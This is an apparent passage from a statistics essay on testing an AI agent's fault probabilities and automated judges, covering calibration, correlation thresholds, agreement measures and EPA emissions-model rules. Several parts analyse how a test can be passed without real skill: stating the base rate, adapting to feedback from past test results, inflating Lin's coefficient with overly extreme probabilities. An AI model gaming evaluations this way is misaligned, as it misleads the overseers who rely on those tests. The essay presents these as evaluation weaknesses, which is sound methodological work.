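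The honest agent now wins, but only narrowly, because the measure still mainly assesses calibration, and telling lines apart adds little to the score. On the Brier score, the honest agent would average 0.20 and the other 0.25, where lower is better. The provider should use the Brier score to choose between agents and a calibration measure to find out what is wrong with the one it has.

### Passing without even knowing the base rate

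Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run without knowing anything about the events at all. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The forecaster gives a probability for one event at a time and learns the outcome before giving the next.
- It chooses from a fixed list of probabilities, such as 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, and may choose at random.
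- The outcomes can follow any pattern. An opponent who knows the forecaster's method may even choose them in response to earlier forecasts, but must fix each outcome without seeing the random choice behind the current forecast.
- The test is the reliability term of the Brier score, calculated over a long series.

Under these conditions, the forecaster can make the reliability term arbitrarily small, with probability arbitrarily close to 1, if the list is fine enough and the series is long enough. This probability comes only from the forecaster's own random choices.

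The forecaster has to choose at random, because an opponent that could predict each forecast could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast would then be wrong by at least 50 points.

One method of forecasting rain uses no knowledge of the weather, only a record of how often it has rained after each forecast. The forecaster chooses from a list of probabilities from 0 to 1. If one of them has matched its observed frequency so far, the forecaster states it. Otherwise, because 0 can never be too high and 1 can never be too low, the list must contain two neighbouring values of which the lower has been too low and the higher too high. For example, it may have rained on 35% of the days with a forecast of 30% and on 38% of the days with a forecast of 40%. The forecaster picks one of the two at random, with odds that make the expected effects on the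 two errors nearly cancel, whether it rains or not.

The calibration error of such methods shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ forecasts, and Gupta and Ramdas (2022) prove in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that this rate can't be improved in general. Even the error of a forecaster who reports the true probabilities shrinks only at this rate, because outcomes vary by chance.

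A stricter calibration test doesn't solve the problem. In their survey *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) consider a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain in a place where two dry days alternate with two wet days. The forecasts are calibrated overall, and on odd and even days separately. They fail only if checked on the days that follow two dry days, when it always rains. Later work showed that a forecaster can pass an infinite list of such checks, including every rule that a computer program could apply.

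Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result beyond calibration to any test that is decided after a fixed number of periods from the forecasts and outcomes alone. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities has at least, say, a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are, then a forecaster who knows nothing about the outcomes can also have at least a 95% chance of passing on every possible series of outcomes. The uninformed forecaster must know the test and be allowed to randomise. Shmaya proved that an uninformed forecaster can also pass practically any test with no time limit that one could write down.

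The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. If nature had to announce its probabilities first, the forecaster could repeat them and pass, because the test passes a forecaster who states the true probabilities. By the minimax theorem of game theory, the order of play doesn't matter in games like this one when both sides can randomise. So the forecaster must also have a random strategy that passes when nature announces nothing.

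These theorems pose a limited threat to the provider because they require an agent that learns each outcome before its next forecast and adjusts its answers to the test. An agent that processes 10,000 complaints before anyone tests its answers can't do that. An agent that receives last week's test results and has been trained to keep its calibration error low comes closer. Stating the base rate is a more practical way to pass because it doesn't require this feedback.

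Foster and Vohra also describe ways around the theorems. One is to limit the kinds of process that may generate the events, which requires the tester to know something about the subject. Another is to compare forecasters, since some comparative tests can identify an informed forecaster if one of the candidates is informed. A proper score such as the Brier score is useful for these comparisons, but testers can't use it to set a pass mark, because the best achievable score depends on how predictable the events are. A score of 0.20 is the best possible if nobody can know more about A's lines than A does, but it would be poor if a technician could spot most of the faults from the customer's description.

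### Calibrated overall but wrong in subgroups

Errors in different groups can cancel out, as in the earlier example of towns and villages, even for an agent whose reliability diagram is perfect. Suppose half of A's lines at each probability belong to businesses and half to households.

| Stated probability | Faulty business lines | Faulty household lines | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 of 25 (40%) | 0 of 25 (0%) | 20% |
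| 0.4 | 15 of 25 (60%) | 5 of 25 (20%) | 40% |
| 0.6 | 20 of 25 (80%) | 10 of 25 (40%) | 60% |
| 0.8 | 25 of 25 (100%) | 15 of 25 (60%) | 80% |

The totals are the same as before, so A's ECE is still 0 and its points are still on the diagonal. But every probability is 20 percentage points too low for businesses and 20 too high for households. If the provider sends technicians to lines above 0.5, it will leave 25 faulty business lines waiting. Adding 0.2 for businesses and subtracting 0.2 for households would lower A's Brier score from 0.20 to 0.16.

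Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues found such errors in their production system. Over all 1.66 million records, the first version of the table predicted almost exactly as many acceptances as the judge gave, with a ratio of 1.01. But the predicted counts were 42% too high in total for criteria that the system estimated would match 1% to 5% of records, and 7% too low for criteria with estimates above 20%.

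This is probably because the same score corresponds to different probabilities for rare and common criteria. Suppose a phrase appears in 80% of matching records and 10% of the others. If 2% of records match, a record with the phrase has a 14% chance of being a match. If 40% match, the chance is 84%. A table fitted to both criteria together, with equally many records from each, would give 68% in both cases. That is right on average but far too high for the rare criterion and too low for the common one.

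Better calibration over all records didn't fix this. The researchers fitted a new table and tested it on customers whose data they hadn't used. Among records that scored high enough to reach the judge, the ECE fell from 0.028 to 0.001, but the estimated total count was still about 15% too high. A standard correction for differing base rates brought the total to within 4% of the truth but raised the typical error for a single criterion from 29% to 67%. The researchers kept the new table without this correction and used the system's error margins to account for the remaining bias. They used the errors measured on past criteria to set separate margins for overestimates and underestimates, which vary with the estimated share of matches.

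To find such errors, the provider has to compare predicted and observed faults within each group, which takes many more checks. If 40 of the 200 tested lines belong to businesses, the average error for businesses has a standard deviation of about 7 points from chance alone, so the provider can reliably detect only errors well above 14 points. Reducing that 14-point margin to 5 would take about 307 tested business lines. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If the provider tests twenty groups at the 5% significance level, a perfectly calibrated agent would fail in one group on average. The provider should therefore choose a few groups in advance, starting with those where a wrong probability would do the most harm, and test enough lines in each.

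## What a correlation with the sample shows and what it misses

The provider may want to sum up its 200 line tests in a single number. A common choice is the correlation $r$ between the agent's outputs and the reference answers. The provider might, for example, accept the agent if $r$ is at least 0.8. Whether forecasters A and B would pass depends on what the provider correlates.

### Single cases and group averages

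Each agent has four groups of 50 lines, so the provider could correlate the four stated probabilities with the four observed shares of faulty lines. Those shares are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% for A, and 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% for B. Both sets rise linearly with the stated probabilities, so $r$ is 1.0 for both agents. B passes the rule even though its probabilities are twice the true rates.

The provider could instead correlate the probabilities of the 200 individual lines with their outcomes, counting a faulty line as 1 and a sound one as 0. Then $r$ is 0.45 for A and 0.26 for B, so the rule now rejects both agents, even though A is perfectly calibrated.

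A's low value follows from its calibration. If a share $p$ of the lines with probability $p$ are faulty, the average outcome at each probability is $p$ itself. The covariance between probabilities $p$ and outcomes $y$ is therefore the same as the covariance of the probabilities with themselves, which is their variance:

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p,y)}{\mathrm{sd}(p)\,\mathrm{sd}(y)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\mathrm{sd}(p)\,\mathrm{sd}(y)} = \frac{\mathrm{sd}(p)}{\mathrm{sd}(y)}$$

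A's probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.224 and its outcomes 0.5, so $r$ is 0.224/0.5, or about 0.45. The square of $r$, 0.20, is the fraction by which A's Brier score is lower than that of an agent that always states the base rate.

When half the lines are faulty, a calibrated agent can reach a correlation of 0.8 only if its probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.4, for example if it gives half the lines 0.1 and the other half 0.9. If its probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the correlation would be only 0.58. The threshold is harder to reach when faults are rare. If 5% of lines are faulty, an agent that uses only two probabilities, one of them zero, would have to give zero to 92% of lines and 0.66 to the rest, and both would have to match the actual fault rates. If customers' messages don't contain that much information, no honest agent can pass.

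Averaging raises $r$ because it removes much of the luck in individual outcomes. The table shows roughly what the provider would find if it had many groups of lines, each with a single stated probability.

| Lines averaged into each point | r for A | r for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

A would pass the 0.8 rule with eight lines per group, and B would pass it with 25. So a reported correlation is hard to interpret unless we know how many cases each point represents.

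### Errors that don't affect r

Adding a constant to every output leaves $r$ unchanged, as with the irritation scores in the first section. Multiplying every output by the same positive number doesn't change $r$ either, because the formula divides by each side's standard deviation. An agent that gave A's four groups probabilities of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 would have the same $r$ as A, 1.0 over the groups and 0.45 over single lines. But a provider that sends a technician whenever this agent's probability is above 0.25 would send one to every line.

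Bland and Altman (1986) give a medical example in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*. Doctors estimate body fat by pinching a fold of skin between calipers, which measure two thicknesses of fat. If one doctor records the full reading and another records half of it, their results have a correlation of 1.0, but nobody could use the two sets of records interchangeably.

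Automated judges can make this kind of error too. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people and two small open models from 2024 score 300 answers written by GPT-2, an early language model, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with average human score | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Average error, in points | 18.6 | 27.7 |
| Average overestimate, in points | 9.5 | 23.0 |

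Noise in the human scores can't explain these low correlations, because two people's scores had a correlation of 0.97 on average. Subtracting 23 points from all of LLaMA's scores would remove its average overestimate but leave its correlation at 0.28.

A higher correlation can also come with a larger average error. On factual questions, Qwen had its highest correlation, 0.68, and an average error of 19.5 points. On questions that tested whether an answer followed instructions, the correlation was only 0.15, but the average error was smaller, at 16.4 points. Someone who chose where to use Qwen by correlation alone would prefer the factual questions, where its scores were further from people's on average.

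Good ranking isn't strong evidence of good calibration either. *Understanding Software Defect Prediction* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 kinds of classifier that estimate the probability that a piece of software contains a defect. Over 36 datasets, the rank correlation between a classifier's discrimination (how well it ranks cases) and its expected calibration error was −0.26. Classifiers that ranked better tended to be slightly better calibrated, but many high-performing runs had large calibration errors. The correlation between discrimination and the Brier score was stronger, at −0.58, partly because the Brier score also reflects discrimination.

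### A wider range of cases raises r

Suppose the agent estimates the signal loss of each line in decibels, and its errors have a standard deviation of 5 and are unrelated to the true loss. In a region with both old and new cables, the true losses have a standard deviation of 10. The agent's estimates then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10^2+5^2}=11.2$, and their correlation with the true losses is $10/11.2 = 0.89$. In a region where all the cables are of similar age, the true losses might have a standard deviation of only 4, and the correlation would be $4/\sqrt{4^2+5^2}=0.62$. The agent makes errors of the same size in both regions, but it passes a threshold of 0.8 only in the first.

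Bland and Altman found this effect when they compared two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. The correlation was 0.94 across all 17 people, but 0.88 for those with readings below 500 litres per minute and 0.90 for those above. The meters can't agree less well in both halves than they do overall, so the correlations are lower because each half covers a narrower range of readings.

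The provider can change $r$ by choosing which lines to test. A's case-level correlation would rise from 0.45 to 0.60 if the provider tested only the lines that A gave 0.2 or 0.8, and would fall to 0.20 if it tested only those that A gave 0.4 or 0.6. Oversampling risky cases can make an estimated error rate more precise, but it distorts $r$ unless the provider weights the cases to account for their inclusion probabilities.

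The spread of the data may also explain some differences between the datasets of Peng and colleagues. They correlated classifiers' average confidence on each dataset with how well the classifiers discriminated there. The average correlation was 0.13 in a collection of five similar projects and 0.79 in the collection where confidence varied most. But the second collection had only four datasets, so each classifier's correlation was based on four points.

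### Unlike groups and extreme points

Mixing two unlike groups can produce a high correlation even if the agent can't distinguish any cases within either group. Suppose repairs take ten hours on average for business lines and two for households. The agent knows these averages, but its predictions otherwise vary at random. If half the repairs are for businesses, and both predicted and actual times have a standard deviation of one hour within each group, the variance between the groups is 16 and the total variance is 17. The correlation is $16/17 = 0.94$, although it is zero within each group. The provider could get a correlation at least as high using only a list of its business customers.

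A correlation within each group can also mislead. In the previous section, A's probabilities were 20 points too low for businesses and 20 points too high for households. Over the four group averages, $r$ is still 1.0 for both businesses and households.

A single extreme case can have a similar effect. Suppose the agent predicts that four outages will last 1, 2, 1 and 2 hours, and they last 1, 1, 2 and 2. The correlation is zero. In a fifth outage, someone digs through a main cable, and the agent correctly predicts that the repair will take ten hours. Including this outage raises $r$ to 0.98. A rank correlation, which replaces each value with its position in the order, gives 0.56, which is lower but still due entirely to the fifth outage. Before relying on $r$, the provider should plot the points and recalculate it without the most extreme ones.

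### How much an observed correlation can vary by chance

Another sample of lines would give a different $r$. Near 1, the possible values bunch together because $r$ can't go any higher, so an ordinary interval of equal width on both sides doesn't fit. The statistician Ronald Fisher solved this by transforming $r$ into

$$z = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

which varies roughly normally, with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ pairs. An observed $r$ of 0.80 gives $z = 1.099$. With 27 pairs, the standard error is $1/\sqrt{24}=0.204$, so the 95% interval for $z$ runs from 0.699 to 1.499. Converting these limits back gives a range for $r$ of 0.60 to 0.90.

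| Pairs | 95% interval for an observed r of 0.80 |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.603 to 0.905 |
| 50 | 0.671 to 0.882 |
| 100 | 0.716 to 0.861 |
| 200 | 0.744 to 0.845 |
| 1,000 | 0.777 to 0.821 |

To put the lower limit at 0.8, the provider would have to observe an $r$ of about 0.905 with 27 pairs or about 0.845 with 200. These values are also the upper ends of the intervals. If the provider accepts any observed value of at least 0.8, an agent whose true correlation is exactly 0.8 will pass about half the time.

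The number of pairs can be much smaller than the amount of data suggests. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, had five models explain in one sentence what a speaker meant in each of 712 interview excerpts. An automated judge scored all 3,560 explanations, and people rated 60 of them. Averaged by model, the judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the human ratings, but with only five models to compare, the p-value was 0.28. A judge that ordered five models at random would reach at least 0.60 in 21 of the 120 possible orders, or about one time in six. Fisher's formula, though very rough for so few points, gives a range of −0.60 to 0.97 for the correlation.

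One of the judge's measures, coherence, had a slightly higher rank correlation of 0.67 with people's overall ratings. But the judge gave 59 of the 60 excerpts the same coherence score, so the measure could not distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Four of the five models had average coherence scores between 4.99 and 5 on a five-point scale, and the ranking depended on those tiny differences. The same study reports that two other measures had a rank correlation of 0.90 with people's ratings of coherence, with a p-value of 0.04. That p-value is an approximation, and counting all 120 possible orders of the five models gives 0.08.

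Fisher's interval assumes independent pairs and roughly normal values. For Qwen's correlation of 0.34 over 300 answers, it runs from 0.24 to 0.44. Tiwari instead used the bootstrap, which doesn't assume normal values, drawing new samples from the 300 answers thousands of times and recalculating $r$ each time. This gave an interval of 0.18 to 0.49, about 1.5 times as wide. Even that may be too narrow, because there were three answers to each of 100 questions and Tiwari resampled the answers individually. The provider's complaints cluster by day, so the provider should resample whole days.

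Errors in the reference answers also lower $r$. The section on human raters describes a correction for this, but it can fail badly when the reliability estimate is poor. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) correlated two measures of how hard images are for a model to learn, and the textbook correction gave values above 1 or below −1 in 70 of 100 image classes.

### Limits of agreement

Bland and Altman recommend looking directly at the differences between two measurements. For each case, we subtract one value from the other, then calculate the mean difference $\bar d$ and the standard deviation of the differences $s$. If the differences are roughly normal, about 95% of them lie between the **limits of agreement**:

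$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,s$$

For their two breathing meters, the mean difference was only −2.1 litres per minute, but the standard deviation was 38.8. They used 2 standard deviations rather than 1.96, which gave limits of agreement of about −80 and 76. They considered differences that large unacceptable in clinical use, despite the correlation of 0.94. The limits were uncertain because only 17 people were measured, and the lower one could have been anywhere from −114 to −45, but even the most optimistic limits would have been too far apart.

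The irritation scores from the first section also look worse by this method. The agent scored four messages 1, 2, 3 and 4, and readers scored them 0, 2, 1 and 3, which gives an $r$ of 0.8. But the agent's scores are one level too high on average, and the limits run from −0.6 to 2.6 on a scale of only 0 to 4.

Limits of agreement are now standard in medicine. *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments*, a systematic review, found them in 85% of the studies it covered. The limits are valid only if the mean and spread of the differences stay the same over the range of measurement. To check this, we plot each difference against the average of the two values. Plotting it against either value alone would create a false trend, because that value is part of the difference.

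Such a plot can reveal errors that a correlation hides. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives an example with a rank correlation of 0.94, where the differences show that low values were overestimated and high ones underestimated. *TRIAGE*, a guide to reporting on clinical AI models, gives an example where one method's readings were close to the other's at low values but fell below them at high values. The limits of agreement, roughly −95 and 41, fit neither the low values nor the high ones well. If the differences grow in proportion to the values, taking logarithms first may help, and the limits then become ratios. For one heart measurement, Bland and Altman found that one method would usually give between 0.80 and 1.27 times the other's result.

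The provider should decide beforehand how large a difference it can tolerate, because the limits don't determine that. They also include the errors of both measurements, so a flawless agent would have wide limits if the readers were erratic. The limits don't suit probabilities of single events either. When a line has a probability of 0.8, the difference from the outcome can only be −0.2 or 0.8. Over all of A's lines, the limits are about −0.88 and 0.88, even though A is perfectly calibrated.

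### Lin's concordance coefficient

Many people still want one number between −1 and 1. L. I. Lin proposed one in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility* (1989). The coefficient measures how closely the points follow the line on which both values are equal, whereas $r$ measures how closely they follow any straight line. With covariance $s_{xy}$, variances $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$, and means $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, it is

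$$\rho_c = \frac{2 s_{xy}}{s_x^2+s_y^2+(\bar x-\bar y)^2}$$

*Reliability Associated with the Measurement of Continuous Variables in Veterinary Medicine* shows that this equals $r$ times a penalty:

$$\rho_c = r \times \frac{2}{v+1/v+u^2}, \qquad v=\frac{s_x}{s_y}, \qquad u^2=\frac{(\bar x-\bar y)^2}{s_x s_y}$$

The penalty factor is 1 if the two sets of values have the same mean and the same spread, and less than 1 otherwise. Over the four group averages, Lin's coefficient is 1.0 for A. It is 0.40 for B, because B's probabilities vary twice as much as the observed shares and are 0.25 too high on average. Lin's coefficient therefore distinguishes the two agents, which $r$ does not.

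Like $r$, the coefficient depends on the range of cases. The table again uses the example of the agent that estimates signal loss with errors of 5 decibels.

| Measure | Varied cables | Similar cables |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation r | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Lin's coefficient | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Limits of agreement | ±9.8 decibels | ±9.8 decibels |

Lin later proposed two measures that, according to *Health status in routine clinical practice*, don't depend on the total range of the data. The coverage probability is the share of differences within a chosen tolerance, and the total deviation index is the tolerance needed to cover a chosen share of the differences. If the agent's errors are roughly normal, about 68% of its estimates are within 5 decibels of the truth in either region.

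Lin's coefficient can mislead badly when one side is yes/no outcomes. Over single lines, A's coefficient is only 0.33, because calibrated probabilities vary less than outcomes of 0 and 1. An agent can raise its coefficient by stating probabilities that are too extreme. If A stated 0.05, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.95 for its four groups instead of the correct probabilities, its coefficient would rise to 0.41, but its Brier score would worsen from 0.20 to 0.21.

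### Slope and intercept

The provider can also fit a straight line that predicts the reference answer $y$ from the agent's output $x$:

$$y = a + bx, \qquad b = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}, \qquad a = \bar y - b\bar x$$

A calibrated agent has a slope $b$ of 1 and an intercept $a$ of 0. This holds for single lines as well as for group averages, because the luck in individual outcomes scatters the points without changing the fitted slope on average. A's slope is 1. B's slope is 0.5 and its intercept is 0, so the provider should halve B's probabilities. With 200 independent lines, the 95% interval for B's slope is roughly 0.24 to 0.76, which excludes 1.

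| | A | B | B with every probability halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| r over group averages | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| r over single lines | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Lin's coefficient over group averages | 1.0 | 0.40 | 1.0 |
| Slope | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 don't guarantee calibration. If 30%, 30%, 50% and 90% of the lines that A gave 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, respectively, had been faulty, the fitted line and the correlation over individual lines would be the same, but every probability would be 10 percentage points off. A reliability diagram would show these errors, which cancel in the fit because the two outer groups are above the fitted line and the two inner ones are below it.

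The slope also depends on which value the line predicts. In the decibel example, a line that predicts the estimate from the true loss has a slope of 1 in both regions. A line that predicts the true loss from the estimate has a slope of 0.80 for the varied cables and 0.39 for the similar ones. The highest estimates usually include a positive error, so the true loss tends to be lower. The provider sees only the estimate when it decides what to do, so it needs the line that predicts the true loss, fitted separately for each region.

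The provider should decide by looking at how far the slope and intercept could plausibly be from their ideal values of 1 and 0, and whether an error of that size would change its decisions. Testing whether they equal those values exactly isn't a good way to decide. R-bloggers' *Concordance Correlation Coefficient* summarises Lin's argument that such a test can reject nearly perfect agreement when the scatter is tiny, and becomes less likely to reject agreement as the scatter grows. An agent with large random errors might pass, even though an agent whose estimates were always 0.1 decibels too high would fail.

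### What a high correlation does support

A high correlation is good evidence that the agent orders cases well. If outputs and reference values are roughly normal, the chance that the agent puts two randomly chosen cases in the right order is $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(r)/\pi$, with the angle in radians. That is about 80% for an $r$ of 0.8 and 86% for 0.9. For yes/no outcomes, an agent can order cases usefully with a much lower $r$. A's correlation over single lines is 0.45, but A gives a faulty line a higher probability than a sound one in 75% of pairs, counting ties as half.

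If the provider has ten technicians and wants to send them to the ten worst lines, the ordering may be all it needs. Han and colleagues similarly suggest using an automated judge to eliminate weak models before people compare the rest. In their study, the judge and the human raters put the same two models at the bottom. This is modest support, since two models picked at random would match the human raters' bottom two one time in ten.

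The agent can order cases much as people do overall and still find different cases hard. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) compared 17 open models with eight people on the 1,600 summaries in SummEval. They fitted a statistical model to each group's ratings to separate the quality of a summary from the strictness of the raters and of each criterion. They counted a rating task as hard if its ratings remained far from what the fitted model predicted. The two groups' estimates had a correlation of 0.37 for quality but only 0.15 for hardness. When they used only the larger models and the three human experts, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but was still only 0.09 for hardness.

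Some of that gap may be noise, because a few ratings per task measure its difficulty only roughly. But the models and people also struggled with different criteria. Checking whether a summary was consistent with its source was hard for the models in 75% of cases and for people in 51%. Judging coherence was hard for the models in 35% of cases and for people in 57%.

A high correlation also suggests that recalibration could help, as it does with B. The provider needs the slope and intercept to make the correction. After the best straight-line correction, the typical error is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the error from always guessing the average. With an $r$ of 0.8, that is still 60%.

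The relationship may not hold for other cases. In one collection of software projects, Peng and colleagues found that more confident predictions went with lower calibration error when the training and test data came from the same project (rank correlation −0.21), but with higher calibration error when the classifiers were applied to other projects (+0.23). Prediction-powered inference, described earlier, doesn't need a recalibrated score, and $r$ affects only how many labels the scores save in that method.

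A high correlation in a reasonably large sample means the outputs are very likely related to the truth. But the relationship could come from something simple, such as the length of a message. Tiwari tested for this by holding answer length constant. The correlation between the judge's scores and people's scores changed from 0.34 to 0.36 for Qwen and from 0.28 to 0.27 for LLaMA, so length explained little of it.

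Even a weak correlation can rule out an unrelated output. With 200 independent pairs, any $r$ above about 0.14 differs significantly from zero. Bland and Altman consider this significance test irrelevant to whether two methods agree, because methods meant to measure the same thing will almost certainly be related.

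## Correlation thresholds in use

The provider would have precedent for accepting a model because its correlation with a sample reached 0.8. US emissions rules and a benchmark for automated judges both use that threshold, and researchers who replace survey respondents with language models often cite a correlation with earlier human results. How well a correlation guards against accepting a bad model depends mostly on the other tests used with it.

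### Models that predict a factory's emissions

A factory can measure the nitrogen oxides in its chimney with a gas analyser or calculate them from process readings such as fuel flow and temperature. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allows some plants to use such a calculation, known as a predictive emission monitoring system, to show that they comply with their emission limits, provided they first test the model against gas samples from the chimney. EPA's *Performance Specification 16* (2023) requires more testing for more consequential uses of the model. A plant that only reports when its emissions exceed a threshold needs at least nine comparison runs and no correlation test. A plant that uses the model to show continual compliance needs at least 27 runs and three further statistical tests, including a correlation test.

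The plant must finish training the model before the certification test begins. It then makes nine runs each at low, medium and high load. In a typical run, technicians sample the chimney gas for at least 21 minutes and compare the average with the model's average for the same period. The current federal text, in eCFR's *Appendix B to Part 60* as of August 2026, sets these requirements for continual compliance:

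| Test | Data | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Relative accuracy | Each load separately | Error of at most 10% above 100 parts per million (ppm), or 20% between 10 and 100 ppm |
| Bias | Medium load | The plant must correct later predictions if the average error is too large to be chance |
| Variance | Each load separately | The spreads of predictions and measurements must not differ by more than chance would explain |
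| Correlation | All loads together | r of at least 0.8 |

Below 10 ppm, a percentage would be too strict, so the average error may be up to 2 ppm instead.

Relative accuracy combines the average error with a margin for chance. If $\bar d$ is the average difference between measurements and predictions over $n$ runs, $s$ the standard deviation of the differences, and $\bar x$ the average measurement, then

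$$RA = \frac{|\bar d| + t\,s/\sqrt{n}}{\bar x}$$

where $t$ is 2.306 for nine runs. Suppose the chimney gas contains 150 ppm on average, the predictions are 6 ppm too low, and the differences have a standard deviation of 9 ppm. The margin for chance is $2.306 \times 9/3 = 6.9$ ppm, so the relative accuracy is $12.9/150$, or 8.6%, and the model passes.

The bias test compares the same two quantities. The average error of 6 ppm is smaller than the margin of 6.9 ppm, so the plant doesn't have to correct it. If the standard deviation were 6 ppm, the margin would be 4.6 ppm, and the plant would have to multiply later predictions by a correction factor. A plant with a noisy model can therefore leave an average error uncorrected when a plant with a more precise model would have to correct it. The accuracy limit partly offsets this, because noise also counts toward the 10%.

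### What the correlation test adds

A model that predicted half the true emissions in every run would have a correlation of 1.0, but its relative accuracy would be at least 50%. The accuracy limit catches the kind of error B makes, which a correlation threshold alone would miss.

The correlation test adds little when emissions vary widely, because a model with errors large enough to fail it would normally have failed the accuracy test already. Suppose a plant emits 120, 150 and 180 ppm at the three loads, and the model is right on average at each load but has random errors with a standard deviation of 15 ppm. At low load its relative accuracy is 9.6%, so it barely passes the accuracy test, but its expected correlation over all loads is still 0.85.

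When emissions hardly vary, a good model can fail the correlation test because of the range effect described in the previous section. Suppose the emissions stay near 150 ppm with a standard deviation of 5 ppm, and the model's errors also have a standard deviation of 5 ppm. The relative accuracy is an excellent 2.6%, but the expected correlation is 0.71.

The rule waives the correlation test if a plant's technical design prevents it from varying emissions enough. That waiver ends if the measured values vary by more than 30% in a later yearly test, and the plant must then do a correlation analysis at the next yearly test. A permanent waiver applies if successive readings are too closely related or the signal-to-noise ratio is below 4. A plant can also skip all the statistical tests at any load where the measured average is below 10 ppm or 5% of the emission standard.

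The tests can all miss the same error. Suppose the model correctly predicts the average emissions at each of the three loads but captures nothing else. Its predictions and the measurements both vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 5 ppm, but the two variations are unrelated. The correlation over all 27 runs is about 0.96, the relative accuracy is typically 4–6%, and the spreads match. The plant could use this model to estimate its yearly total, but not to detect a faulty burner that raises emissions while the load stays constant.

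A plant can also improve its results by discarding runs, since it may make twelve at each load and reject three. If it always rejected the three with the largest errors, the standard deviation of the remaining errors would be about 40% smaller. If average emissions are below half the legal standard, the plant divides the error by the standard instead of by the measured average. A plant that emits 110 ppm under a standard of 300 could then pass with an error of nearly 30 ppm, more than a quarter of its emissions. Dividing by the standard is easier to defend than discarding runs, because an error of 30 ppm wouldn't hide a violation at that level.

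### Where the emissions limits came from

When EPA adopted the rule in *Performance Specification 16 for Predictive Emissions Monitoring Systems* (2009), it responded to some commenters' complaint that predictive models had to be accurate to 10%, while the corresponding rules for gas analysers allowed 20%. EPA replied that the 20% limit reflected what analysers could do in the 1970s, and that data from installed predictive systems showed that an overwhelming majority could repeatedly meet the 10% limit.

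There is evidence that good systems can meet the 10% limit, but not that a 10% error is harmless. The notice gives neither kind of evidence for the correlation threshold of 0.8. Several commenters expected the threshold to be hard to meet where the process varied little, and one proposed the permanent waiver for related readings and weak signals. EPA accepted the waiver and kept the threshold at 0.8.

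The rule also does not account for chance variation in the correlation, although the previous section showed that an observed 0.80 from 27 pairs has a wide margin of error. This matters less because the correlation is not the only requirement.

### Checks after certification

Once a model has its certificate, eCFR requires more frequent but smaller checks.

| Check | Comparison with chimney gas | Correlation test |
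|---|---|---|
| Every day: are the sensors working? | None | No |
| Every quarter without a yearly test | At least 3 half-hour measurements | No |
| Every year | At least 9 runs at normal load | No |
| After a failed audit or a significant change | Full certification test again | Yes, for continual compliance |

The routine audits check the differences between predictions and measurements but not the correlation. This makes sense because the yearly test covers only the normal load, where emissions may vary too little for a correlation to be informative. The number 0.8 also appears in the schedule as a criterion for retraining the model, which is optional after the initial and yearly tests.

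Three measurements a quarter can detect only large errors. In the example with an average of 150 ppm and differences with a standard deviation of 9 ppm, the average of three differences has a standard error of 5.2 ppm, and the audit's 10% limit allows an error of 15 ppm. If the model drifts to 20 ppm too low, it still has about a 17% chance of passing one audit, but only a 3% chance of passing two in a row. A model that is 12 ppm too low will usually pass, as it should, because its error is within the limit.

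As under the inspection rules for factory lots, a model with a good record is audited less often. If a model passes every quarterly audit in its first year and then the yearly test in its second, one mid-year audit can replace the quarterly ones. After any failure, the quarterly audits resume until the model has passed a full year of them and another yearly test. The plant must also recertify the failed model within 60 operating days or 180 calendar days, whichever ends sooner.

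During the 2005 public consultation, one commenter proposed dropping the second-year audits after a good first year. EPA insisted on a test about halfway between the yearly ones, to prevent long malfunctions. Others wanted no quarterly audits because they considered the models inherently reliable, but EPA knew of no data to support that claim.

The rule also limits where a good result applies. Before certification, the plant must state the range of each input over which the model works. If a reading later falls outside its range, the plant can't use the resulting predictions to show compliance. If the plant hasn't supported those ranges with data, the model is valid only for the inputs that occurred during the certification test. If the type of fuel affects the predictions, the plant must normally test each fuel. An internet provider could apply the same principle by having its staff handle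 complaints in a new language, or about a new kind of router, until it has checked the agent on such complaints.

### A benchmark for automated judges

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) used a correlation threshold of 0.80 to choose automated judges. The NVIDIA researchers took 1,994 answers written by language models to questions from six datasets, on topics including technical support and corporate documents. Three people compared each answer with a reference answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. Then 54 models did the same task. Each model scored every answer twice, swapping the order of the reference and generated answers, and the researchers averaged the two scores.

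A judge first had to reach a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 of the 54 did. Han and colleagues took the threshold from a guide to correlation coefficients, published in an emergency medicine journal in 2018, that labels values from 0.80 to 1.00 "very strong". That label doesn't depend on how the judge's scores will be used or how reliable the human scores are.

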